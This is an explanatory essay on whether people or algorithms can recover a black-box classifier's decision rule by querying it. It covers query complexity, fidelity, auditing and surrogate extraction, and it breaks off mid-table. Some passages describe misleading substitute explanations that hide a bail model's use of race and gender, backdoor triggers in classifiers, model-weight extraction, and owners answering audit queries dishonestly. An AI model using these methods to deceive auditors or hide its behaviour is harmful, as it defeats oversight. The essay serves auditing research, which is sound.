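# Can People Work Out a Black-Box Classifier's Decision Rule by Querying It?

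## What it means to recover a decision rule from queries

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts messages into spam and not spam, and a program that advises judges on bail sorts defendants into risky and not risky. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) describe a classifier as a function that takes the values of an input's features (such as the words in a message, or a defendant's age and record) and returns a class. The decision rule is that function, or a statement of it. It gives the class for every possible input, however the system computes it.

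People who want to know a decision rule often cannot look inside the system. The owner may keep the code secret, or the classifier may be a neural network, whose behaviour depends on so many numerical weights that a list of them would not help most readers. Outsiders can still sometimes submit inputs and observe the outputs. A query is one chosen input together with the output it returns. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inner workings, and white-box access a full one. Black-box access is the weakest of the three, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that it lets an auditor test situations that have not yet arisen.

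Some systems return only the class for each query, while others return a probability for each class, which gives more information per query.

### Three switches and a light

Three wall switches, a, b and c, control one light. Each switch can be on or off, so there are eight possible settings. The light is on when (a or c) and not b, meaning that at least one of a and c is on and b is off. The example comes from *Reverse-Engineering of Boolean Concepts*, by Kettner, Heinrich and colleagues, a re-analysis of an experiment in which people worked out such circuits by trying the switches.

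| a | b | c | Light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | off | off |
| off | off | on | **on** |
| off | on | off | off |
| off | on | on | off |
| on | off | off | **on** |
| on | off | on | **on** |
| on | on | off | off |
| on | on | on | off |

The three settings that turn the light on are the positive instances of the rule.

Suppose someone can flip the switches but cannot see the wiring. Before the first query, the last column could hold any pattern of on and off, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The candidate set, meaning the rules that fit everything observed so far, starts with all 256. Each answer fills in one row of the table and rules out the half of the candidates that have the other value there.

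| Query | Switches on | Light | Rules left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | | | 256 |
| 1 | none | off | 128 |
| 2 | a | on | 64 |
| 3 | c | on | 32 |
| 4 | b | off | 16 |
| 5 | a and b | off | 8 |

In the rows tested so far, switches a and c each light the lamp, and b puts it out. Three rows remain untested (a with c, b with c, and all three together), so eight rules still fit, one for each way of filling in those rows. The eight include the true rule, but also "exactly one of a and c is on, and b is off" and "c is on, or a is on without b".

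Without any assumptions, identifying the rule takes all eight queries. People can manage with fewer because they do not consider all 256 rules plausible. For example, someone who assumes that b cuts the power whatever the other switches do has only the row with a and c together left to test after query 5. That assumption is correct, though the five answers did not establish it. Formal results on the number of queries needed depend heavily on which rules one considers possible at the start.

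### Four goals

Somebody who claims to have worked out the circuit might mean any of four things:

- they can predict the light for settings they have not tried;
- they can state the rule in words;
- they can build a second device that behaves the same way;
- they can say whether the rule has some property, for instance whether switch b has any effect.

If switch b were race and the light were a bail decision, the question about b would be the one auditors try to answer when they test for discrimination. Studies often treat these goals as the same, but even with three switches, a person can meet one without meeting another.

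Checking a property can take very few queries. Queries 2 and 5 alone (a on its own, then a with b) prove that b matters. At that point 64 rules are still possible, all of which depend on b, and the person knows nothing about the other six settings. Proving that b never matters requires querying all four pairs of settings that differ only in b, which is the whole table. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) likewise distinguishes estimating one quantity of a trained classifier from learning the classifier. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) argues that reconstructing the model first and then reading the property off the reconstruction always gives a higher error. Model owners also have a reason to keep these goals separate, because an audit could double as a way of copying the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias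 Probes* (2026) therefore recommends queries that are informative about the property and reveal as little as possible about the model.

Copying a circuit doesn't require understanding it. Someone who records all eight answers in a lookup table has a perfect duplicate, but may never have noticed that b works as an off switch. Security researchers do something similar to neural networks. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) recovered working weights for two-layer networks from inputs and outputs alone. The attacker then has another neural network, which is no easier to read than the original.

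Queries can at best identify a family of systems that behave alike. For example, no query can distinguish "(a or c) and not b" from "(a and not b) or (c and not b)", which are wired differently but always give the same output. Jagielski and colleagues note the equivalent for a common type of neural network: multiplying the weights and bias going into a neuron by a positive number, and dividing the weights going out by the same number, changes no output. *XAudit* (2022) turns this into a condition on audits. Queries can test a property only if any two models that agree on every input also agree on the property.

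The question "Does b ever change the light?" meets that condition, but "Does a wire run from b into the box?" does not, since the box might ignore the wire. Likewise, when an auditor asks whether a system "uses" a forbidden feature, queries can settle whether the output ever depends on the feature but not whether the system reads it. A system can also discriminate on the basis of a feature that is not among its inputs. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that screened applicants to a London medical school in the 1970s and 1980s. It had no field for ethnicity but still discriminated against ethnic minorities through surnames and places of birth.

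In the switch example, a person can succeed at prediction and fail at statement, or the reverse, even though these two seem the closest pair. Someone who memorises the table can predict every output without being able to state a rule. Someone else can give the rule as "a or c, as long as b is off", which a marker would accept, but take "or" to mean "one but not both" and so predict the wrong output when only a and c are on.

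Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether the same people could both predict a classifier's output and state its rule. Their 200 participants looked at jagged curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in class A or class B. A peak in one stretch of the curve meant A and a valley there meant B. Highlighting marked that stretch, more accurately for some groups than for others. Participants had 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without. In the group of 51 with fully accurate highlighting, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right. When the researchers then asked what pattern the AI used, 12 of those 23 named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else, and 2 reported no pattern. In the group whose highlighting was slightly misplaced, 17 people named the right pattern, but only 8 of them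 got at least 16 test trials right. The counts of people who named the pattern are imprecise, because a curve's shape is hard to put into words and a bare mention of "peaks" could count as correct. Even so, judging by prediction alone would have meant crediting nearly half of the best predictors in the fully accurate group with a rule they did not state.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, scored these goals separately. Their auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had only query access to 32 models that predict how stroke patients fare. For each one, it wrote a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to the answers and meant for people to read. The surrogates tracked the audited models closely, with a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match. In 69 of 72 runs, Astra also found the flaw that the researchers had planted. The surrogates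 were good enough for prediction and would serve as approximate copies, but they had a median of 128 terms, and few people would call that a rule stated in words.

### Choosing inputs and being shown examples

The person at the switches chose every setting, but much of the evidence on which rules people find hard comes from experiments in which the experimenter chooses the examples and presents them with their classes. Baer and colleagues' participants did not choose their examples either. In *Is it better to select or to receive?* (2014), Markant and Gureckis call it selection when learners choose the examples and reception when they are given them. In the earlier *Category Learning Through Active Sampling* (2010), they observed that laboratory studies of category learning tend to use reception.

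In the circuit example, someone who chooses the settings can cover all eight in eight queries, while someone who watches them come up at random, all equally likely, will need about 22 observations on average to see every one. Real examples are rarely spread so evenly. If the household hardly ever touches b, an observer could watch for weeks without seeing any evidence that b does anything.

But people who choose their own queries have to think of the informative setting. Someone who believes the rule is "a or c" and tests it only with b off will get four confirmations out of four. So difficulty scores from reception experiments may overestimate or underestimate the difficulty for people with black-box access. Choosing seems to help on average, at least in the abstract concept-learning task of *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, which replicated an advantage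 that Markant and Gureckis had found.

The same divide exists outside the laboratory. The Tow Center's *Reverse Engineering*, a guide for journalists, distinguishes algorithms to which a reporter can send any input through an online interface from algorithms whose outputs alone are visible. Its example of the second kind is a set of teacher rankings released through a public-records request without the data behind them. The guide calls this second situation the more common one for data journalists. Guidotti and colleagues raised the question of whether an investigator can query at will or has only a fixed set of records, but set it aside because the literature at the time had too little on it.

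### Fidelity, and why 95% agreement can be the wrong rule

The usual score for a stated rule or a surrogate model is fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the classifier. For a classifier f, a stated rule r and inputs x that come from a distribution D,

fidelity(r) = Pr[ r(x) = f(x) ], with x drawn from D.

Fidelity depends heavily on D. Suppose the household has b on together with a or c only 5% of the time. Then the statement "the light is on when a or c is on" has a fidelity of 95%, even though it is wrong on three of the eight settings and leaves out a switch that can turn the light off. If the eight settings are weighted equally, its fidelity drops to 62.5%, the same as that of "the light is never on". Computing fidelity separately for each class, a practice that *Unifying VXAI* (2025) records in its review of evaluation methods, helps expose such cases. With equal weights,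 "never on" agrees with the circuit on none of the three settings that turn the light on, and "a or c" agrees on only two of the five that leave it off.

Spot checks on typical inputs can miss the cases where a recovered rule is wrong. Someone who tests the 95% rule on 20 settings drawn from the household's habits has about a 36% chance of seeing no disagreement. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish fidelity on a chosen distribution from functional equivalence, which requires the same output on every possible input and so guarantees 100% fidelity on any distribution.

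The disagreements can also concern what an auditor most needs to check. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a bail classifier that used race and gender, then wrote substitute rules for it that mentioned neither. Two of these had fidelities of 97.3% and 98.2%. The researchers showed law students either the real rule or a substitute and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the real rule said yes, compared with 70% and 88% for the two substitutes. The 41 students were spread over four versions, so each percentage is based on about ten people, but the gap is very large. A third substitute, with a fidelity of 98.9%, did mention race and gender, and 10% trusted it. All three substitutes had nearly the same fidelity, so an auditor could not have used it to tell which ones hid the classifier's use of race and gender.

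The clinical models give a milder case. In eight of the 32, the flaw that Liu and Yang planted shifted the prediction for patients who met two or three conditions at once, who were 6% to 13% of all patients. For comparison, they had an analyst fit a surrogate of 42 terms, which had almost no way to express such a combination. Its mean R² over the 32 models was still 0.959, and its lowest was 0.904. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a related gap for open language models that stand in for closed ones, where agreement in predictions did not imply agreement on which features drove them.

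A stated rule can have perfect fidelity to a classifier on the data and still differ from the classifier's actual rule, as Lakkaraju and Bastani prove with a small construction. The classifier outputs 1 when a forbidden feature is zero or more, and the stated rule outputs 1 when a permitted feature is zero or more. The two features always take the same value in the data, so the classifier and the stated rule agree on every input the data can contain. An auditor who can choose inputs can reveal the difference by making the permitted feature positive and the forbidden one negative, in which case the classifier returns 0 and the stated rule predicts 1.

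## Theory: how many queries a rule requires

The three-switch circuit had 8 settings and 256 possible rules. In general, n on/off features give 2ⁿ inputs, since each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. A rule assigns one of two outputs to each input, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) rules. Ten features give 1,024 inputs and 2^1024 rules, a number with 309 digits.

Counting the rules gives a minimum number of queries. Someone who has received q yes/no answers has seen one of at most 2^q possible sequences of answers. If more than 2^q rules were possible at the start, at least two of them lead to the same sequence, and nothing the person has observed can tell those two apart. So singling out one of N candidate rules takes at least log₂ N queries in the worst case, even for someone who picks each query in the light of all the earlier answers. When every rule is possible, log₂ N equals 2ⁿ, which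 is the whole table. (For a classifier with k classes the logarithm has base k, because each answer can take k values.)

This is only a lower bound, and for some classes of rules no strategy comes close to it. The query complexity of a class is the number of queries needed, in the worst case, to reach a given goal, which here is exact identification of the rule.

### Four classes of rules

Suppose a lender approves everyone whose score, a whole number from 0 to 1000, reaches some cut-off. There are 1,002 possible rules, because the cut-off can be any of the 1,001 scores or lie above 1000, so that nobody passes. Submitting a score of 500 shows whether the cut-off is at most 500 or higher, and either answer leaves 501 rules. Repeated halving then leaves at most 251, 126, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, after ten queries in total. Nine queries cannot be enough, since log₂ 1,002 is about 9.97.

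Next, take a light with n switches that comes on only when every switch in some unknown subset is on. The other switches do nothing. With all the switches on, the light must be on. From there, the investigator turns off one switch at a time, turning it back on before trying the next. The light goes out exactly when the switch that is off belongs to the subset. This takes n queries, and since there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, the lower bound is also n.

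An exclusive or can cover more than two features. Its output is positive when an odd number of the features in the subset are on. The investigator can again find the rule with n queries, each with one feature on and the rest off, because the output is positive exactly when that feature is in the subset. If the designer may have inverted the output, there are twice as many possible rules, and one more query with every feature off shows whether it is inverted.

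The last class contains the rules that are positive on exactly one input, like a combination lock. Angluin (1988) used an adversary argument in *Queries and Concept Learning* to show that identifying such a rule can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries. In this argument, an opponent chooses no rule in advance and answers "negative" to every query while two or more inputs remain untested. Each answer eliminates only one candidate rule and is consistent with all the others that remain, so the investigator has to test every input but one. With 20 features, that is 1,048,575 queries, or about twelve days at one query a second. If all inputs are equally likely to be the positive one, the average is still about 524,000 queries.

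For 20 on/off features (or, in the second row, one score), the counts are:

| What the investigator knows in advance | Candidate rules | Lower bound from counting | Queries in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2^1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| The rule is a cut-off from 0 to 1000 | 1,002 | 10 | 10 |
| Some subset of features must all be on | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 |
| Exclusive or over some subset | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 |
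| The same, possibly inverted | 2,097,152 | 21 | 21 |
| Positive on exactly one input | 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,575 |

### Why the class matters more than the length of the rule

The rule "all 20 features are on" belongs to two of these classes, because it is a conjunction of features that must be on and it is positive on exactly one input. Someone who knows that the rule is such a conjunction can identify it in 20 queries. Someone who knows only that there is a single positive input might happen to try the all-on setting first, but no order of testing identifies every rule in that class in few queries. The number of queries needed therefore depends on which alternatives the investigator has to exclude, not on the rule alone.

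A rule's length is a poor guide to how many queries it requires. Written with "and", "or" and "not", the rule "all 20 features are on" contains each feature once. An exclusive or (XOR) of the same 20 features contains each one at least twice, once plain and once negated, because turning a feature on sometimes makes the output positive and sometimes makes it negative. The XOR rule is therefore at least 40 mentions long, but an investigator who knows that the rule is an XOR needs only 20 queries. People find XOR much harder than that number suggests.

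A small change to the class can also greatly change the number of queries required. If a conjunction can require some features to be off and others to be on, it can single out any one input, and Angluin's bound of 2ⁿ − 1 applies. Nearly all of those queries go toward finding the first positive instance. After that, the investigator can change one feature at a time and see which changes turn the output negative, which takes only n more queries.

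Angluin also studied a more informative kind of query, in which the learner proposes a whole rule and an oracle either confirms it or returns an input on which it is wrong. If the learner may propose any rule, log₂ N of these queries suffice for any class of N rules. The learner proposes the majority vote of all the remaining candidates, so any counterexample eliminates at least half of them. For rules with one positive input, the majority vote is "never positive", and the counterexample is the positive input. One such query replaces a million ordinary ones. A deployed classifier does not answer these queries, but a complaint from someone it treated wrongly can provide a counterexample.

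Counterexamples matter just as much for rules made of alternative conjunctions without "not", such as "(a and b) or (c and d and e)". Angluin's method takes a positive instance that the current hypothesis misses and turns its features off one at a time, keeping each one off if the output stays positive. The features still on at the end form one of the conjunctions. For m conjunctions over n features, this takes at most mn ordinary queries and m + 1 proposals, so three conjunctions over 20 features take at most 60 queries and 4 proposals. But Angluin showed that if the oracle only confirms or rejects a proposal, without giving a counterexample, some classes with 20 features and 11 conjunctions require at least 1,023 queries.

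A class of rules can be learned with few queries when a good query is always available, meaning one that removes a sizeable share of the remaining candidates whatever the answer. Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues proved an equivalence of this sort for all of Angluin's query types: whether a polynomial number of queries suffices for a class depends on whether subsets of the class have good queries. Conjunctions and exclusive ors have good queries at every step, but rules with one positive input have none, because a negative answer always removes exactly one candidate.

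Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, show that a query can look good on its own but combine poorly with others. They consider backdoors, where an attacker has trained a classifier to return a chosen class whenever a secret trigger appears in the input. The defender knows H possible versions of the classifier, each with its own working trigger, and wants to find a trigger that works on the version they face. Hwang and Seok construct two families of versions. Across the versions, each query returns each class equally often in both families, so any first query is equally informative in both. In the fast family, different queries reveal different binary digits of the hidden version's number, so each answer adds new information. In the slow family, the answers can eliminate one version at a time. With 48 versions, the fast family takes 5 queries and the slow one 15, and the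 gap grows without limit as H increases.

If the defender learns only whether the trigger worked, and not which other class the classifier returned, both families take 47 queries, as with the combination lock. Hwang and Seok also trained image classifiers to reproduce families of 12, 24 and 48 versions, and the query counts matched the theory exactly. Because these classifiers were built for the purpose, the match shows that trained networks can behave this way, but not how often real backdoors resemble either family.

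Theorists have not settled on one number to describe a class. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys eight notions of dimension that researchers have used to bound query counts.

### Shallow trees, few relevant features and weighted sums

Someone querying a real classifier rarely knows in advance that its rule has a specific form, such as an exclusive or, so theorists have studied broader classes of rules that could plausibly include a useful classifier.

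A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows a branch according to the result. Its depth is the largest number of tests on any path. For trees over on/off features, *XAudit* cites a 1991 algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour that recovers the tree exactly from queries, in time polynomial in 2^depth and the number of features. The exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable. A tree of depth k can test k features and be positive on only one of their 2^k combinations, so even an investigator who knows which k features matter may need 2^k − 1 queries. That is 15 queries for a depth of 4 and over a million for a depth of 20.

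Other classifiers use only a few of the many features they receive. Suppose one receives 1,000 on/off features and uses three. The investigator first tries random inputs until one is positive and another is negative. This takes few queries because, unless the output never changes, each output occurs on at least one in eight inputs. The two inputs differ in up to 1,000 features. The investigator changes half of those features in the positive input to their values in the negative one. If the output turns negative, the changed half contains a relevant feature; otherwise the other half does. Repeating this on the half that contains a relevant feature leaves, after about ten steps, two inputs that differ in a single feature and get different outputs, so that feature matters.

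Repeating the search for each of the other relevant features takes about ten queries, plus any needed to find a suitable starting pair. Filling in the table for all three features takes at most eight more. The lower bound from counting is 36 queries, since about 36 billion rules depend on exactly three of 1,000 features. A table covering all 1,000 features would have 2^1000 rows.

This search depends on choosing inputs, which makes the problem tractable. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, review the same problem for a learner who sees only random examples and describe it as notoriously hard. The difficulty is computational, since the best known algorithms take time that grows roughly as the number of features raised to a power proportional to the number of relevant ones.

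Koriche and Bounia's own algorithm drops the assumption that only a few features matter. It looks for the small set of features that best predicts the classifier's output when the rest vary at random. For on/off features that are on half the time, it searches for groups of features whose exclusive or correlates with the output. The number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of features, but it also grows as 1/θ⁶, where θ is the weakest correlation the search must not miss. With 20 features, θ = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the sample sizes in the proof come to about 137 million queries for a single intermediate estimate, while the full truth table has only about a million rows. The guarantee becomes useful when there are far more features, or when only strong correlations matter.

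A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and gives the positive output when the sum is above some value. With continuous features, no finite number of yes/no answers can determine the weights exactly. According to *XAudit*, getting within an error of ε takes on the order of d log(1/ε) queries for d features. For 20 features and a 1% error, d log₂(1/ε) is about 133, before multiplying by a constant that the formula leaves out.

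Exact recovery can take far more queries even when the features are on/off. A linear rule can single out any one input by giving a weight of +1 to each feature that must be on and −1 to each that must be off, with a threshold that only an exact match passes. Linear classifiers therefore include the combination lock, so exact recovery with 20 features takes at least 1,048,575 queries in the worst case.

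### Approximate recovery

Most auditors would accept a rule that is wrong on less than 1% of inputs. They can check a proposed rule by drawing random inputs and comparing its output with the classifier's. If the rule disagrees with the classifier on a share ε of inputs or more, the probability that q independent random queries all agree is at most (1 − ε)^q. For an error of 1% and a confidence of 95%, the investigator needs

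0.99^q ≤ 0.05, so q ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

So 299 queries without a disagreement are enough. If one query disagrees, the same claim requires 473 queries in total. Neither number depends on how many features there are or how complicated the rule is.

The calculation holds only if the queries are random draws from the distribution on which the error is supposed to be low, and if the investigator fixed the rule before seeing the answers. Inputs that the investigator picked because they seemed interesting don't count, however many there are.

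To see why the second condition matters, suppose there are 2²⁰ candidate rules and the investigator picks one that fits all 299 answers. Any particular bad rule has at most a 5% chance of fitting them. But 5% of 1,048,576 is about 52,000, so a great many bad rules could fit by luck, and the investigator might have picked one of those. To guarantee that no bad rule survives, with 95% confidence, it suffices that

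2²⁰ × 0.99^q ≤ 0.05,

which gives 1,678 queries. If every rule over 20 features is a candidate, the same formula gives about 72 million, which is more than the number of inputs. That makes sense, because a lookup table can fit any set of answers perfectly and still be wrong everywhere else. The simple remedy is to fit the rule on some queries and then test it on 299 fresh ones.

People usually revise their rule when a test fails and then test again, which gives them several chances to pass with a wrong rule by luck. Angluin handles this by adding up the probabilities of error over all the guesses. One way to keep the total below 5% is to allow half of that 5% for the first guess, a quarter for the next, and so on. The first guess then needs 368 agreeing queries, and each later guess needs about 69 more than the one before.

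The combination lock is easy to learn if a small error is acceptable. If all 20-feature inputs are equally likely, the rule "never positive" is wrong on one input in 1,048,576. It will pass a test of 299 random queries more than 99.9% of the time, which is the correct result because its error is far below 1%. Angluin used this class to show that exact identification can require 2ⁿ − 1 queries even when approximate identification requires a number of random examples that grows only in proportion to n. But if the one positive input is the backdoor trigger, an auditor who accepts "never positive" has failed to find the trigger.

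### Auditing one property

An auditor can check whether a classifier has some property by first recovering the whole rule. *XAudit* states as a theorem that if a learner can identify the classifier exactly in T queries, then an auditor can decide the property in T queries. The proof is that after T queries the auditor knows the rule and can work out the property without querying again. This requires that the classifier's outputs determine the property and that the auditor can compute it.

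T is only an upper limit, because the auditor can stop as soon as all the remaining candidates agree on the property, as they did about switch b after two queries. If the rule is a conjunction of features that must be on, the auditor can find out whether feature 7 matters with one query, by turning it off and leaving the rest on. One query is also enough for an exclusive or. The combination lock requires no queries, because every rule in the class depends on every feature.

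How many queries an audit saves depends on the property. If the auditor of the combination lock instead asks whether feature 7 is on or off in the one positive input, the audit takes 524,288 queries in the worst case, enough to rule out every input with feature 7 on or every input with it off. And if any rule is possible, as with the three switches, showing that a feature never matters takes exactly as many queries as learning the rule.

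Determining exactly whether a feature affects a classifier's output often takes too many queries, so *XAudit* also analyses a test that needs fewer and works for any class of classifiers. The auditor draws random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature and looks for a pair with different outputs. If at least 1% of pairs have different outputs, 299 pairs (598 queries) will include one with 95% probability. If no pairs do, the test never gives a false alarm. If some pairs do but fewer than 1%, the test comes with no guarantee.

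Extra information can help far more than extra queries. Suppose a linear classifier returns, along with its output, the nearest input that would have received the other output. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the difference between the two inputs is proportional to the weights. A feature's weight is therefore zero exactly when the two inputs have the same value for that feature, and *XAudit* proves that a single query is enough to check this. Another kind of explanation gives a region around the input in which the output stays the same. In the worst case, this adds nothing to the plain output, because the region can extend away from the boundary and give the auditor no further information about the boundary's location.

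Recent work narrows down a property of a classifier without learning the classifier itself. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) generalizes ordinary learning theory from a classifier's error to other properties of the classifier over a distribution of inputs. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) applies the stopping idea to large language models. Its auditor considers the surrogates in a family of neural networks that match the model's scores on all past queries to within a tolerance. The range of fairness values among these surrogates narrows as queries accumulate. That range is trustworthy only if some surrogate in the family resembles the real model, so the result depends on the class, as before.

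The model owner can also run most of the evaluations. Estimating a proportion to within a margin g by plain sampling takes on the order of 1/g² evaluations, so a margin of one percentage point takes about 10,000, up to a constant factor. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), the owner runs these evaluations to support a public claim about the model, and the auditor checks the claim with on the order of 1/g, or about 100. The auditor needs more than black-box access, since the protocol also involves running the program that generates the test cases. Reducing the auditor's evaluations could matter a lot when each one requires a human judge.

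All of these counts depend on who controls the queries. In the framework of *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, the owner prepares the pool of inputs that the auditor chooses from, so the auditor can turn off one feature at a time only if the pool happens to contain the right inputs. Dishonest answers are a worse problem, because the owner could answer every query from a different model and, as *XAudit* notes, the auditor cannot detect this from the answers.

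How much an auditor can establish under such restrictions is an open problem. Cen and Alur, in *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, argue that black-box access is the minimum an auditor should have but may be inefficient or even ineffective alone, and ask how much more information a meaningful audit needs. They list three open research directions: tests that balance the aim of the audit against constraints such as trade secrets, audits that resist manipulation when access is limited, and a description of the "frontier" of achievable audit objectives. They do not define a class of rules or a query count to bound. A more precise question would be how many queries, at minimum, are enough for a given class, property and form of access. The results above answer that for linear classifiers with truthful explanations and for a few other cases. Nobody has a useful description of the class for the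 large neural networks that auditors most often face.

### What the counts leave out

Query complexity measures only the number of queries, not the work between them. That work includes remembering every answer, keeping track of every remaining candidate rule and working out the best next query. Angluin pointed out that keeping an explicit list of the candidates is infeasible in most domains, even for a computer. A person cannot do it for the 256 possible rules of a three-switch circuit.

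The number of queries is also a poor guide to how much a person has to remember. Bisection takes ten queries, but the person needs to remember only two numbers, the highest score known to fail and the lowest known to pass. The combination lock could take a million queries, but the person would only have to remember the last combination they tried. By contrast, a rule that depends on six features in no regular way has a table of just 64 rows, and most people would struggle to see any pattern in it. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research that finds people can handle at most about four or five interacting variables.

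Drawing conclusions about a classifier can be computationally hard even when no queries are needed. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) discusses how to find a set of features, none of them superfluous, that keeps one particular prediction the same with at least a given probability. This is NP-hard even for a decision tree that the investigator can see in full and so doesn't need to query. No known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. The paper proves that the corresponding problem for the tree's overall behaviour, averaged over all inputs, can be solved efficiently when the features vary independently or when a fixed dataset stands in for the distribution of inputs.

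Probably the most important omission is that the counts are for someone who already knows the class of rules, while a person usually has to guess it. Suppose someone tests 20 features one at a time, starting with everything off, and finds that features 3, 8 and 15 each turn the output on. If the rule is an exclusive or over some subset, they have identified it. But the rules "3 or 8 or 15" and "exactly one of 3, 8 and 15" would give the same answers. Most people would surely think of "or" first. To find out that they were wrong, they would have to turn on two of these features together, a query that is not included in the counts because someone who knows the class doesn't need it.

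## Auditing algorithms tested on models whose rules are known

Computer scientists have devised many procedures for working out a classifier's rule from queries. They usually test a procedure on a classifier whose rule they can inspect, such as a decision tree they trained or a rule they made up, and compare the recovered rule with the real one. Many published tests are weaker because they use a neural network or an ensemble (a large set of trees whose predictions are combined by vote), which nobody can read as a rule even with full access to the model. The researchers then report only fidelity, which can be high even when the recovered rule is wrong, as the bail classifiers showed.

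| Procedure | What the auditor gets | What it needs besides queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit a readable surrogate | An approximate rule for the whole classifier | Inputs like those the classifier normally receives |
| Query where candidate rules disagree | The same fidelity from fewer queries | A family of rules with a member close to the real one |
| Obscure a feature | A score for how much the information in that feature matters | A dataset that records the feature |
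| Change one attribute in matched pairs | Examples in which the attribute changes the output | Pairs that make sense as inputs |
| Ask for explanations | Faster recovery or a faster audit | An owner who explains truthfully |

### Fitting a readable surrogate

Ordinary decision-tree programs repeatedly split their training data, so they have fewer examples for each new test. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN avoided this by querying the neural network it was approximating. As *X-TREPAN* (2015) describes it, when a branch has fewer examples than a set minimum, TREPAN generates enough new inputs to reach the minimum and uses the network to classify them. It also starts by growing the branch that adds most to the tree's fidelity to the network.

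Bastani, Kim and Bastani developed this idea further in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017). They estimate how inputs are distributed, then choose each test in the tree by drawing new inputs that satisfy every earlier test on the path and querying the classifier on them. For a model of diabetes risk with 384 features, they used 1,000 such inputs per split, so their 31-node tree, which has 15 splits, took at least 15,000 queries. On six medical classification problems, the trees' agreement with the black box was between 0.84 and 0.997 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. CART, a standard tree program, scored lower on all six.

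But the extracted trees were not very stable. Across ten trees extracted from the diabetes model, an average of 52% of the nodes matched with 2,000 samples, and 67% with 20,000. Two auditors running the same algorithm on the same classifier with 2,000 samples could get trees that differ in about half their tests, so it would be a mistake to treat any one tree as the classifier's rule.

A later algorithm, from *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), calculates how many queries are enough to keep the extracted tree's error below a chosen level with a chosen probability. This guarantee covers only inputs from the distribution that generated the queries, and it depends on how many examples the tree misclassifies. The paper applies the algorithm to gender bias in language models.

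For classifiers that read text, short rules based on words still do poorly. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models for tasks such as spam and toxicity detection, then fitted rules to them. Averaged over five two-class tasks, a rule that checks for one word agreed with the model on 61.4% of test inputs, and a rule that checks for 32 words agreed on 74.6%. Always guessing the model's more common answer would score between 50% and 57%, depending on the task. Rules built on signals from inside the network reached 80.4% with one signal and 91.6% with 16. Short rules for these models therefore exist, but someone with only black-box access cannot read the signals they use.

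Another option is to explain one decision at a time instead of recovering the whole rule. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model to queries near one input. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found on five datasets that the fidelity of linear surrogates and ordinary trees fell sharply as the audited network became more complex, even close to a single input. The fidelity of a hybrid of tree and neural network fell much less, though the hybrid is presumably harder to read. Checking such surrogates also takes many queries. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), which fits curves instead of straight lines, used 50,000 generated inputs to measure local fidelity.

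### Querying where candidates disagree, and keeping the tree short

An auditor with few queries should use them where the answer is most uncertain. *XAudit* recommends the query whose least helpful answer would leave the fewest candidate rules. For a cut-off score, that query halves the range of possible cut-offs.

Real candidate sets are far too large to list, so auditors commonly use a committee instead. The auditor fits several trees to different random subsets of the answers so far and queries the input on which their votes are most evenly split. But if every tree has missed an interaction between two features, the trees will agree on the wrong answer for inputs where it matters, and the auditor won't query those inputs.

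Zhou, Alufaisan and Kantarcioglu (2018), in *Data Mining with Algorithmic Transparency*, wanted trees that were short as well as faithful. They also wanted few queries, because queries can cost money and a burst of them can look suspicious, so they capped the number at 10% of the size of the black box's training set. Their method pairs the decision tree with a kernel classifier, here a support vector machine (SVM), which can draw a curved boundary between classes and is more stable than a tree when data are scarce. The SVM helps to choose the queries and the tree is for people to read. Each round has three steps:

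1. Fit both models to all the answers so far.
2. From a pool of real inputs, shortlist the ones closest to the SVM's boundary, where its prediction is least certain.
3. Query the input on the shortlist that most clearly belongs to one existing leaf of the tree.

For step 3, each leaf α has a typical point μ_α, and the probability that input x belongs to it is

Pr(x → α) = exp(−β·d(x, μ_α)) / Σ_j exp(−β·d(x, μ_j)),

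where d is distance and β sets how sharply the probability falls with distance. With β = 1 and two leaves, an input at distances 1 and 3 belongs to the nearer leaf with probability 0.88. An input at distance 2 from both gets 0.5. The method prefers the first input, because its answer is less likely to force the tree to grow a new branch.

Zhou and his co-authors tested this on five kinds of black box and four datasets. In one of the five, the black box was itself a decision tree, so a surrogate tree could in principle have matched it exactly:

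| Data (hidden rule is a tree) | Queries, at most | Leaves: committee | Leaves: SVM and tree | Fidelity: committee | Fidelity: SVM and tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
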